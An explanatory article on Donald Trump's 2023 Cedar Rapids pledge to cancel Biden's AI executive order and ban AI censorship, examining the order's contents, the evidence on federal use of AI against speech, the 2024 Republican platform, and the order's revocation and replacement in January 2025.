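# Trump's 2023 pledge to cancel Biden's AI order and ban the use of AI to censor

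## What Trump promised in Cedar Rapids, and the order he promised to cancel

On 2 December 2023, at a campaign rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, Donald Trump promised to cancel President Joe Biden's executive order on artificial intelligence (AI) and to ban the use of AI to censor American citizens. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it with another order. Trump revoked Biden's on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the US Code note that CounselStack reproduces. Three days later, in an order printed in the Federal Register (2025), he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. On 20 January he also signed a general order against government interference with Americans' speech, but he signed no rule banning the use of AI to censor.

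### The rally and the words

Trump was a former president seeking the Republican nomination, and the contest was to open with Iowa's caucuses on 15 January 2024, 44 days after the rally. The rally was a "Commit to Caucus Event" at a community college and his second of the day, after one in Ankeny, according to *‘Righteous Crusade’*, a report by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative newswire. *Trump jump-starts Iowa caucus turnout effort, blasts Biden in Cedar Rapids* (Barton, 2023), a report in the Cedar Rapids newspaper The Gazette, put the crowd in the Kirkwood Community College gymnasium at close to 1,000, though Trump spoke of thousands from the stage.

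Biden had been arguing that a second Trump term would endanger American democracy, and Trump used the speech to make the same charge against Biden. CNN (2023) reported that Trump's campaign handed out new signs reading "Biden Attacks Democracy". AI was one of his examples, and he spent about half a minute on the order and the ban.

Roll Call's *Donald Trump Holds a Campaign Rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa* (2023), a time-stamped transcript, gives the exact wording of the pledge. It is one 27-word sentence in a speech of nearly 77 minutes and about 12,400 words. Trump had raised censorship earlier in the speech. Five minutes in, he accused Biden and his allies of trying to "crush free speech, censor their critics" and jail their main rival. At about the 12:36 mark, he told the crowd that Democrats wanted to control "your speech" and "your social media", then moved on to electric cars and dishwashers.

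The passage begins at about 13:33, with Trump promising to end "the era of hoaxes and witch hunts and censorship". He then claimed that "just this week" Biden's Homeland Security secretary had "admitted" that the administration was "weaponizing artificial intelligence to target American citizens for political speech". He added, "He admitted it. Well, at least he was honest." Trump pledged that once re-elected he would cancel Biden's order on AI and would also "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", ending the sentence with "on day one". He said Democrats made such "attacks on democracy and freedom" because they feared losing a fair fight, and by 14:39 he had moved on to the border and the economy.

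The promised ban addresses Trump's accusation more directly than the promised cancellation does. Even if the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was using AI against political speech, cancelling an order that Biden had signed a month earlier would stop the practice only if the order had authorised or encouraged it, and Trump did not claim that it had. In this passage, he did not describe what the order contained, quote the secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, or name the occasion on which Mayorkas had supposedly made the admission.

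### What the wording leaves open

Trump did not say whose use of AI he would ban. The accusation just before the pledge was about a government department, which suggests that he meant federal agencies. But a minute and a half earlier he had complained about control of social media, where the companies themselves do most of the content moderation and rely heavily on software to remove, label or demote users' posts. A free-speech plan he issued in December 2022 targeted both agencies and platforms.

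The difference matters legally because a president can order an agency to stop using a tool but cannot command a private company in the same way. A ban covering platforms would have needed further legal authority, most obviously an act of Congress, and the companies could have challenged it under the First Amendment. The sentence also leaves unclear whether the ban would apply when officials ask or pay someone else to do the filtering.

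"Censor" is just as open to interpretation. Deleting a post because of its opinion clearly counts, but it is less clear whether the word covers software that ranks a post lower, attaches a fact-check, or flags it for a person to decide on. The pledge also doesn't quite match Trump's accusation. He had accused the government of targeting people for political speech, which could mean watching or investigating them without removing anything they wrote, but he promised to ban the censoring of speech in general. Taken literally, that ban would allow AI surveillance of political speech but prohibit spam filters. It would also protect "American citizens", although moderation software seldom has information about a poster's citizenship.

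The phrase "on day one" comes at the end of the sentence, after both verbs, and most listeners would have heard it as a deadline for both promises. Grammatically, it can also apply to the ban alone. News reports differed in how they presented the timing. The Post Millennial's *Trump vows to protect free speech by revoking Biden’s executive order* split the quotation in two, which attached the deadline to the ban. The Daily Caller News Foundation gave both promises in one sentence and left out the deadline. The Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI* printed the whole sentence.

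### Who reported it

These three outlets, all on the right, account for the early coverage. The Washington Examiner put the pledge in its headline and tied the cancellation to free speech, a link Trump had not made explicitly. It attributed the accusation against Mayorkas to Trump but changed the verb, reporting the claim that Mayorkas had used AI to "censor" political speech. It was also the one that noted that private platforms often use AI to moderate content. It cited government funding for iVerify, a United Nations-backed programme that helps developing countries identify false claims, as an example of federal involvement. Some Republicans had attacked that funding as contrary to the First Amendment, but it supported a project aimed abroad, whereas the accusation against Mayorkas concerned a department using AI against Americans.

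The Post Millennial quoted the whole passage alongside a statement Mayorkas made when Biden signed the order. Mayorkas said that DHS was "already deploying AI responsibly" and that he had set up the department's first AI task force in April 2023. Nothing the outlet quoted from his statement concerns political speech.

The general press did not cover the pledge. Barton's long report in The Gazette covers the death penalty for drug dealers, mass deportation, the travel ban, health insurance, ethanol and trade, but does not mention AI. AP's *Trump calls Biden the ‘destroyer’ of democracy* led with the line in its title, as did CNN, and neither mentioned the AI order. Online, another sentence from the speech spread more widely. Biden's campaign circulated a clip in which Trump appeared to say that his side had been waging "an all-out war on American democracy", but the fact-checking site Snopes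 concluded that neither the audio nor the context supported that interpretation.

When Trump won the election eleven months later, The Washington Times (2024) returned to his Cedar Rapids pledge to describe what he would do about AI.

### What the Biden order contained

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, 33 days before the rally. The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), is 36 pages long and mostly assigns tasks to agencies, each with a deadline. Very little of it bound anyone outside the government.

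The main exception was a reporting duty for the most powerful AI models. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. He gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, what the order calls dual-use foundation models. The definition covers models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), can do many kinds of task, and pose, or could easily come to pose, a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such risks are helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

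A company in this position had to tell the government about:

- its training runs, under way or planned, and how it protected them against sophisticated threats;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the file of numbers that amounts to the finished model, and how they secured it;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

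Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report if a single data centre could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would take about eleven and a half days to reach the 10²⁶ threshold. Biden's order did not require companies to get permission before training or releasing a model.

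The order's next most important provisions covered testing and standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, had 270 days to write guidelines for safe development and red-teaming, along with benchmarks for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Department of Energy had to build tools to check whether a model could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Other provisions covered power grids and similar infrastructure, and the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

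Biden asked the Commerce Department to report within 240 days on ways to prove where content came from, to detect AI-generated images, video and text, and to label them, for instance with a watermark (an embedded mark that is hard to remove). The report was also to cover ways of stopping generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Guidance would follow the report, and agencies would then receive instructions on labelling the content they published. The order did not require private users or platforms to label anything.

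The civil rights section dealt with discrimination by automated systems. Biden wanted a report from the Attorney General on AI in sentencing, parole, policing and prisons. He also wanted guidance for federal contractors that used AI in hiring, and guidance on tenant screening and public benefits. The last large part covered the government's own use of AI. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies for the president, had 150 days to set minimum safeguards for uses that affect people's rights or safety. Biden discouraged agencies from banning generative AI outright for their staff. Much of the rest of the order covered visas for AI specialists, patents, workers, health care and privacy.

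### Where the order touched speech

None of this deals with content moderation. The Federal Register text does not mention social media or censorship, and it contains no instruction to remove, demote or label a citizen's post. The many tasks it assigns to DHS, the department Trump accused, concern critical infrastructure, cyber defence, weapons risks, immigration and theft of intellectual property.

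The order mentions speech only in passing. The opening section lists "disinformation" with fraud, discrimination and bias as harms that irresponsible AI could make worse, but sets no task for dealing with it. The statement of principles mentions the "chilling of First Amendment rights" as a danger of improper data collection, so Biden was asking agencies to protect free expression there. The red-team results that companies had to report included those on using software "to influence real or virtual events". The phrase is vague enough to include propaganda, but companies would be reporting how a model behaved in a test.

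Two provisions of the order concern messages that people send or see. Biden encouraged the Federal Communications Commission, an independent regulator, to support the use of AI to block unwanted robocalls and robotexts. No other part of the order favours AI that stops messages from arriving, and Trump's ban, read literally, might cover this use. Biden also asked the housing department for guidance on how anti-discrimination law applies to housing and credit advertisements on digital platforms, including where algorithms choose who sees them.

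MRC Free Speech America's *Initiative #7* (2025), from a conservative group that campaigns against what it regards as censorship by technology companies, places the order seventh on a list of 57 "censorship initiatives" of the Biden administration. The best support for critics who see the order as a censorship measure is probably a line in the part on agencies' own use of AI. OMB was to recommend testing and safeguards against "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs" from generative AI. "Misleading" and "inflammatory" can be read broadly, and a company that hopes to sell to the government has a reason to build its chatbot accordingly. The line gives some support to the worry about pressure on chatbots, but it concerns what AI produces in government service and gives no agency power over what citizens write.

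OMB's first draft of the guidance, released on 1 November 2023, a month before the rally, had already proposed limits on the practice that Trump promised to ban. The draft, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by OMB's director, Young (2023), listed the purposes for which agencies should presume that an AI system affects people's rights. The first was "Decisions to block, remove, hide, or limit the reach of protected speech". An agency using AI to control or meaningfully influence such decisions would have to adopt the minimum safeguards by 1 August 2024 or stop using the system. The safeguards that Biden's order had suggested for such uses included telling people about the AI, monitoring it, and giving anyone it harmed a human review and a remedy.

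This fell well short of a ban. Young exempted the intelligence agencies from the safeguards and excluded national security systems entirely. A chief AI officer could waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations. The guidance did not cover private platforms. A suspicious reader could add that nobody writes rules for a practice without expecting some agency to engage in it. Even so, Trump was promising to cancel the order that had called for this guidance, which would remove part of the basis for a limit on government use of AI against speech.

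OMB issued the final guidance on 28 March 2024, the last of the 150 days Biden had allowed (OMB 2024). According to the law firm Mintz (2024), it still included freedom of speech among the rights that bring a system under the rules. The guidance also moved the deadline to 1 December 2024. By then, an agency had to have the safeguards in place, obtain an extension or a waiver, or stop using the system.

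## Whether the government was using AI to censor Americans

Trump's only evidence for the pledge was the admission he attributed to Mayorkas. Press accounts of what Mayorkas said that week contain no such admission. Republicans in Congress used emails, grant records and testimony to make a more substantial case that federal officials had pushed social media companies to restrict posts and had paid for research on moderation software. Very little of that evidence shows an agency using AI on Americans' speech.

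### What Mayorkas said that week

Judging by the date and subject, Trump was most likely referring to something Mayorkas said in an interview on Tuesday 28 November 2023, four days before the rally, at a Washington conference on AI run by the news outlet Axios. In Roll Call's transcript, Trump asks the crowd "Did you hear that?", as if they might have seen the remark in the news or in a clip. No other public remark by Mayorkas that week seems to fit better.

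Mayorkas told interviewer Ina Fried that DHS was bringing AI into its criminal investigations and preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to *Mayorkas*, the write-up by Axios, which hosted the interview. Customs officers were using AI to spot unusual traffic patterns among vehicles crossing the Mexican border, hoping to catch fentanyl. Investigators had used it to generate images of how a missing child would look years later. Rascon, covering the interview for the government technology site MeriTalk, reported Mayorkas's example of a truck that the software flagged in 1.4 seconds and that was carrying about 75 kilograms of narcotics. Mayorkas also hoped to use AI to predict where wildfires would occur.

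One use Mayorkas described is more closely related to speech. According to Defense One's *DHS aims to lead in fight against ‘adversarial’ AI*, he said AI could go through interviews and other reports, often thousands of them, and find connections an investigator would have missed. Although similar software could sort political statements as easily as drug cases, Mayorkas presented it as a way to help investigators with their own files, and none of the three accounts mentions using it on social media posts.

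Defense One listed disinformation, alongside biological weapons, among the AI risks DHS was trying to reduce. Mayorkas wanted the public to have better "digital literacy", by which he meant basic education programmes. Axios quoted him calling the "politicization" of core security work "extraordinarily worrisome". Someone who already believed that DHS treats conservative opinion as disinformation could hear in this a plan to use AI against it. That is probably the most charitable way to connect the interview to Trump's sentence, though the listener would have to assume both that conservative opinion was the target and that AI was the method.

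Any account of the interview would have led with an admission that a federal department was using AI against citizens for their politics, though all three reporters could have left something out. Axios (2023) had offered a live stream of the summit, from which Trump's supporters could have cut a clip, but no recording, transcript or clip containing such an admission appears to be publicly available. Even The Post Millennial, which had good reason to print one, instead used a statement Mayorkas had made a month earlier.

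### The department's rules for its own AI

DHS had issued a policy on its use of AI on 14 September 2023. NewsBusters, one of its harshest critics, quoted the main promise in *Mayorkas Issues ‘Pinky Promise’ to Not Weaponize AI Against Americans* (2023), which was that DHS would acquire and use AI only in ways "consistent with the Constitution" and other applicable law. The department also promised not to build AI systems that make or support decisions based on the "inappropriate consideration" of traits such as race, religion, age or disability. The list as NewsBusters quoted it does not include political opinion, so a citizen worried about political targeting would have to rely on the general promise to follow the Constitution, including the First Amendment.

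DHS also regularly disclosed its uses of AI, as Potomac Officers Club, an events group for government contractors, noted in its summary of the Axios interview. An executive order that Trump signed in his first term required the disclosures.

None of this proves that DHS kept its word. Dan Schneider of MRC Free Speech America dismissed the policy as a "pinky promise". NewsBusters, which belongs to the same organisation, pointed to the department's record on speech, and most of the Republican evidence concerns that record.

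### The Disinformation Governance Board

In April 2022 DHS announced a Disinformation Governance Board. The name drew criticism, and conservatives called it Orwellian. PolitiFact listed the examples DHS gave of its existing work on disinformation. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, countered election disinformation from foreign governments. Customs and Border Protection ran publicity to correct what smuggling cartels told migrants about US immigration policy, and the disaster agency FEMA corrected false rumours during emergencies. In the last two cases, officials were answering false claims with statements of their own, which does not remove anyone's speech.

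Mayorkas told Fox News, "We're not the opinion police", HSToday reported. He said he had set up the board so that work against Russian, Chinese and Iranian disinformation would not infringe people's rights. He gave CNN and NBC similar assurances, according to Crime and Justice News' *Mayorkas Says DHS Information Board Is Not 'Orwellian'*. But on 24 August 2022 DHS announced that he had terminated the board and rescinded its charter on the recommendation of an advisory council, according to MRC Free Speech America's *Initiative #6* (2025). There is no known case of the board getting a post taken down.

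Its connection with AI is slight. In autumn 2022 Senator James Lankford, a Republican, asked Mayorkas how DHS planned to use "advanced data analytics technology" and which of its offices would run it. Lankford (2022) complained that Congress had to learn about the department's disinformation work from news reports and leaked documents. Such secrecy gives critics good reason to suspect the worst, but Lankford was asking about a plan and offered no evidence that a system was in use.

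DHS was also pulling back at the time. A ProPublica investigation, excerpted by Election Law Blog, found that the department had cancelled a series of planned contracts to track disinformation and study its connection with violent attacks. In August 2022, election officials from Colorado and Florida wrote privately to Mayorkas, pleading for help with threats.

### Emails to the platforms

The evidence against CISA is stronger because it includes the agency's own emails. In August 2023 Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee (2023) wrote to Mayorkas citing messages that CISA officials had sent to employees of Twitter and Facebook. They objected partly to "switchboarding", in which CISA forwarded reports of false election posts to the platforms, which then decided what to do. Two of the cited emails were sent on 27 and 29 October 2020, when Trump was president, and another on 1 February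 2021, in Biden's second week.

A House subcommittee had already held a hearing on 11 May 2023. In the transcript, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Censorship Laundering*, the chairman calls DHS the "nerve center" of a government scheme to censor millions of Americans, laundered through supposedly independent organisations. The law professor Jonathan Turley (2023) testified that the effort had reached LinkedIn and, reportedly, private messages on WhatsApp. His testimony relied partly on emails from *Missouri v. Biden*, a lawsuit over officials' contacts with platforms. The journalist Benjamin Weingarten (2023) described a regime of "mass public-private censorship". He cited the same lawsuit, a second one, *Hines v. Stamos*, and a report by the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against such programmes. He also cited a report by the DHS inspector general that the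 department's intelligence office took part in counter-disinformation work.

These documents show contact between officials and companies, and they may show pressure. When a company removed a post, it is still disputed whether it would have done so anyway. Mayorkas denied the charge under oath. In an exchange with Senator Josh Hawley, transcribed in Grabien's *Flashback*, he called it "unequivocally false" and said DHS was not meeting companies to ask them to censor on its behalf. Hawley replied that the emails showed otherwise. On Mayorkas's view, an official who forwards a post and leaves the decision to the platform has not asked for anything, so both men could cite the same message as evidence. Nina Jankowicz, who had briefly been the public face of the disinformation board, made a similar argument in a PBS interview, *Govt Communication With Social Media Is Not Censorship* (2023).

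Republicans' best evidence that government pressure worked concerns the White House. In a report announced in the House Judiciary Committee's *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024), House investigators described a months-long White House campaign to make Facebook, Google and Amazon suppress books, videos and posts. They found that by the end of 2021, Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their moderation policies in ways that addressed the administration's criticism. If the investigators are right that the pressure caused these changes, officials did reduce what Americans could post. But these officials worked in the White House, while Trump had accused Homeland Security, and they were pressing companies to change their rules rather than running AI on citizens' posts.

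In 2025, after Trump returned to office, a DHS spokeswoman announced an evaluation of CISA's election work, focused particularly on misinformation, according to Fox News' *Mayorkas believes their 'misinformation' is dangerous, but his 'disinformation' is necessary*.

### Shellenberger's argument about AI

The journalist Michael Shellenberger tied these complaints to AI in testimony to the Senate Homeland Security Committee on 14 September 2023, eleven weeks before the rally and the same day DHS issued its AI policy. Shellenberger (2023), in *AI For The People*, cited Mark Zuckerberg's statement that AI, not a person, took down more than 95% of the hate speech Facebook removed. He also wrote that 99% of Twitter's takedowns had started with machine learning. This makes the White House emails more relevant to Trump's accusation, because if officials can persuade a company to change its rules,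 its software will apply the new rules to millions of people.

Shellenberger then traced federal money. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited proposals in 2015 for tools to detect manipulated images and video, and in 2019 it started a successor programme aimed at deepfakes. In May 2022 it began a third programme, to trace how misinformation spreads. Shellenberger told the senators that the 2015 programme "directly resulted in" the AI tools that leading platforms now use. For this he cited DARPA's programme page and grant notice, which show that the agency paid for research but not that Facebook or Twitter adopted the results.

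Two DARPA grantees, the analytics company Graphika and the University of Washington, also worked on moderation as members of the Election Integrity Partnership, which Shellenberger said CISA had created in 2020. The partnership reported classifying almost 22 million posts as parts of "misinformation incidents" between August and December that year, during Trump's first term. That figure counts posts that researchers sorted into categories, whether or not platforms removed them.

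Shellenberger's claim about Covid-19 comes closest to what Trump alleged, because it involves a DHS agency using AI on citizens' speech. He said he believed that the agency, CISA, had used AI in 2021 to flag posts about Covid in bulk, through a partnership with the Virality Project, which the Stanford Internet Observatory and others had set up. But he cited no document at that point to show that CISA had used AI or directed anyone else's use of it.

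Shellenberger conceded that mass flagging might be lawful if officials neither coerced nor rewarded companies. A federal appeals court had just ruled that White House pressure on Facebook was unconstitutional but that CISA had probably not violated the First Amendment. The court reversed its finding on CISA the following month.

He also acknowledged that people at the companies, not the software, decided what to censor. He quoted the Federal Trade Commission's June 2022 warning to Congress, sent during Biden's presidency, that even well-intended AI tools could lead to "bias, discrimination, and censorship". His remedy was quite unlike Trump's. He wanted Congress to stop funding contractors that advocate more censorship and to make platforms let users choose their own filters, which would leave much AI moderation in place under different control.

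### Federal grants for moderation tools

House Republicans published their most detailed findings on AI on 6 February 2024, two months after the rally, so Trump could not have relied on them. But the spending they describe had begun in 2021, when the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, opened a grant programme on "Trust & Authenticity in Communication Systems". *After Trump's Election, Several NSF-Funded Censorship Tools Go Missing* (2025), a conservative account in The Federalist, reports that twelve teams received first-phase grants and six went on to receive $5 million each, for a total of $39 million. That total is consistent with first-phase grants of $750,000 each, the amount The Washington Times (2024) reported for the University of Michigan's project, WiseDex.

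WiseDex is one example of what the money funded. Its developers started with a false claim, found keywords that tended to appear in posts repeating it, and translated them into other languages. A platform's staff could then use the keywords to flag matching posts automatically. A person would review each flagged post and could label it as misinformation with a browser plug-in, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Web-based tool WiseDex combats spread of misinformation online*.

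House investigators quoted a blunter pitch, in which the researchers promoted WiseDex as a way for platforms to "get people off our backs" over how they handled misinformation, according to The Washington Times. This is the strongest point in the report. The government was paying for a product meant to help companies restrict posts while avoiding blame, and some of those posts would have been lawful political speech. But the grant led to little. The University of Michigan Center for Social Media Responsibility reported that NSF turned down the team's proposal for second-phase money, and that the researchers were left looking for chances to deploy parts of the system.

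The investigators did not have all the NSF documents they wanted. On the day the report came out, the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, subpoenaed NSF because it "has not produced the highest priority documents", according to the Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024). Further records might have shown a platform using one of the tools at an agency's request. In *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, Harriet Hageman, a Republican on the subcommittee, accused NSF of hiding its role and quoted the report's description of the projects as tools that "can be used by governments and Big Tech" to restrict viewpoints. That description covers only what the tools could do, not whether any agency had used them to remove an American's post.

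Three senior Democrats on the House Science Committee responded the next day in *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee Targeting* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2024). They called the report a "baseless partisan attack" and said that the researchers, including students, had faced death threats from online mobs. They defended research on misinformation as protection against China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They did not specifically address the grants for moderation software or the awkward sales pitch.

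### Whether the evidence concerns Biden's order

Almost all of this happened before Biden signed the AI order in October 2023. The emails date from 2020 and 2021, the NSF programme opened in 2021, and Mayorkas had closed the disinformation board fourteen months earlier. None of these activities needed the order's authority, so cancelling it would not have stopped a grant or an email to a platform. Mayorkas spoke after the signing, and Axios noted that DHS had a long list of tasks under the order. But his examples of AI at work were tools the department already had.

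The Republican argument most relevant to the order came in December 2024, after Trump had won the election. In a follow-up report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, the House subcommittee extended its complaint from grants for moderation tools to federal efforts to control AI itself. That argument can apply to the order's line on "misleading" and "inflammatory" AI output, but it is not relevant to Trump's charge against DHS.

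## How the promise to cancel the order was repeated and carried out

Trump repeated the pledge a week after Cedar Rapids, on 9 December 2023, at the New York Young Republicans' gala. According to Rev's *Trump Gives Keynote at New York Young Republicans Gala Transcript* (2023), he promised at about 51:45 to cancel Biden's "dangerous" AI order. He then began to repeat the ban, but broke off after the words "ban the US", probably a mistranscription of "ban the use". He said instead that he would ban "everything having to do" with censoring Americans' speech, without mentioning AI. About a minute earlier he had promised to break up Biden's "illegal censorship machine" on day one, but he gave no deadline for cancelling the AI order and did not repeat the accusation against Mayorkas alongside it.

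Ten days later, at a rally in Waterloo, Iowa, Trump did not mention the order. In a speech of about an hour, recorded in Rev's *Trump Holds Rally In Iowa*, his only related words were "We will restore free speech", in a list with gun rights and elections. He made other day-one promises, including ending Biden's electric vehicle mandate and cutting federal money for schools that push critical race theory. The AI pledge was therefore not a fixed part of his rally speech, even in the month he made it.

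### The party platform of July 2024

The promise became party policy the following summer. The Republican Party (2024) included it in the economic chapter of its platform, under the heading "Champion Innovation", between passages on cryptocurrency and space. The party promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order", which it said "hinders AI Innovation" and imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology's development. In its place, the party supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

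The passage contains no ban on using AI to censor. The closest promise is in a later chapter and does not mention AI. There, the party said it would forbid the federal government to collude with anyone in censoring "Lawful Speech", cut off money to institutions that take part in censorship, and hold the officials involved to account. This is clearer than Trump's sentence in Cedar Rapids because it specifies that the ban applies to the federal government and covers officials who work through someone else. The party had separated the two parts of the pledge, treating the order as an economic problem and censorship as an abuse of government power.

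The party did not explain which ideas in the order were radical or left-wing. Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* (2024) reported that the Republican National Committee gave no further reasons for the repeal and that Trump's campaign did not answer a request for comment. Defense One connected the platform with the Cedar Rapids pledge but noted that Biden's order did not deal with content moderation.

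The Republican platform committee approved the draft on 8 July, The Washington Times (2024) reported that day. Convention delegates adopted it on 15 July, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*, which attributes the earlier vote to the national committee's executive committee. TIME dated the adoption to 8 June, a month too early. The platform was the party's first new one since 2016 and, at 16 pages, was about a quarter as long as the old one.

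### What supporters and critics expected

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected mainly to how Biden had made the policy. He told Defense One that Biden had "politicized this issue" by claiming so much authority alone, and had derailed growing bipartisan support for legislation. In R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, he added that the White House should not have tried to make AI laws "by executive decree". His argument favors leaving AI policy to Congress, and it would apply equally to a Republican president who replaced Biden's order with a sweeping one of his own. One weakness of the argument is that Congress had taken no substantial action on AI by July 2024, as Defense One reported.

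Industry supporters objected to the burden of regulation. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that the order forced officials to create "new, complex burdens on small businesses and innovators" and risked handing America's lead to China. The order's reporting requirement hardly supports his point about small businesses, since it applied to models and computing clusters so large that few companies could afford them. His worry makes more sense as a prediction about the rules agencies might write later. The investor Ben Horowitz had complained in December 2023 about attempts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D", a reference to the order's thresholds for computing power, and said his firm would support like-minded candidates. Neither he nor Szabo based his case on censorship.

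The critics TIME interviewed feared different losses. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, said scrapping the order would "feel like going back to ground zero". She also distrusted the phrase "human flourishing", which she saw as a quiet departure from human rights and civil liberties. Unlike those established legal frameworks, "flourishing" gives citizens nothing to invoke against an agency. Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order in Biden's White House, expected people to lose protection from biased or unfair automated decisions. He summed up Trump's message as "You're on your own". Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute feared that repeal would come before the order had any lasting effect.

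Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that both parties were concerned about safety and national security. To support his point, TIME cited a poll in which 75% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. The poll question was not about Biden's order, but Ipsos did ask about the order's initiatives in a poll cited by Defense One, and found more than 70% support in both parties for many of them. Republican support was weaker for admitting more skilled immigrants, at 39%, and for the measures on AI in criminal justice and health care.

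Divyansh Kaushik of American Policy Ventures told Defense One that the order was mostly about gathering information, and that without it Congress and agencies would lack the facts they needed to write good rules. An unnamed source at a technology trade association thought repeal would be "inconsequential" except for the reporting duty, because many of the order's deadlines had already passed. This prediction proved largely correct in January 2025.

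### The revocation of 20 January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order within hours of returning to the White House. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancels 67 of Biden's executive orders and 11 of his presidential memoranda. The AI order is the 59th of the 78 items, between an order on Covid-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions related to the West Bank. It is listed only by number, date and title.

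Trump gave no reason specific to AI. In the opening section he blamed Biden for "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) programmes, opening the borders and "climate extremism". The document mentions "artificial intelligence" only in the title of the revoked order and does not mention speech or censorship. The government's subject index for the document includes climate change and DEI but not AI.

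The complaint about DEI is the stated reason that best fits the AI order, which had a section on discrimination by automated systems. It would also match the platform's phrase about "Radical Leftwing ideas". But Trump did not make that connection, and the opening section was not meant to explain every item on the list, which also includes Biden's arrangements for who would run the Department of Agriculture if its secretary could not.

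In the rescission order, Trump also told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, two White House offices, to review everything the government had done under the 78 revoked actions and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. They had 45 days to propose more Biden orders to cancel. Their review included agencies' work under the AI order, which Trump told his technology advisers to review three days later.

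### The replacement order and its fact sheet

It had been unclear whether Trump would replace the AI order, but on 23 January he issued *Executive Order 14179* (2025) in its place. He used it to call for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and made it national policy to strengthen America's "global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The new order does not mention free speech or censorship.

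The order set three tasks:

- Trump's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser were to review at once everything done under the Biden order and identify whatever conflicted with the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those measures, or propose to do so.
- The same three advisers had 180 days to write an action plan for AI.
- OMB had 60 days to revise two memoranda, one of them the March 2024 guidance on agencies' use of AI.

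Trump qualified the first task with the words "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". If an agency could not drop a measure immediately, it had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed until it could.

The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), presents all this as a campaign promise kept. It takes its wording from the platform, again calling the Biden order "dangerous" and saying that it "hinders AI innovation", and its closing line describes American leadership in AI as "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". Instead of "Radical Leftwing ideas", it uses the replacement order's milder phrase about ideological bias. It adds a complaint about "onerous and unnecessary government control" of AI development and does not mention censorship.

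The fact sheet also gets the sequence wrong. It lists the revocation of the Biden order among the things the 23 January order did, although the text of that order refers to Biden's as already "revoked". Trump made the same mistake in a December 2025 order, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he wrote that he had revoked his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry" under the replacement order. The error understates how quickly he acted, because the earlier revocation met the deadline of "day one".

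### What ended at once and what survived

The reporting duty for developers of the most powerful models ended on 20 January. *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*, an Associated Press report (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025), described the duty as the only major part of the order still in operation. Biden had based it on the Defense Production Act, which remained law, so a president could impose a similar duty again.

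The reporters found that most of the order's other work was "largely done". Agencies had spent more than a year studying AI's effects on cybersecurity, education, workplaces and public benefits. Revoking the order could not undo finished studies, but it did stop work still in progress. Eric Gastfriend, executive director of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, said agencies had frozen their work on Biden's AI policies after the revocation, before Trump signed the replacement order.

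Regulations were harder to remove. Kaushik had warned in 2024 that agencies would have to use formal rulemaking to withdraw any final rule that followed from the order. One such rule applied non-discrimination requirements in health programmes to AI systems. The need for rulemaking explains why Trump let agencies propose changes as well as make them, and why he asked for exemptions in the meantime.

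The OMB guidance, which included safeguards for freedom of speech, also remained after Trump cancelled the order that had called for it. He gave OMB 60 days, until 24 March 2025, to revise it. Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of Biden's science office, told O'Brien and Parvini that the revision would show "which Americans' rights and safety" the new administration thought worth protecting.

Trump at first left in force another of Biden's AI orders, signed on 14 January 2025 to speed up the building of AI infrastructure. It is not among the 78 items, and Trump did not revoke it until 23 July 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The delay suggests that on his first day in office he was not trying to undo everything Biden had done on AI.

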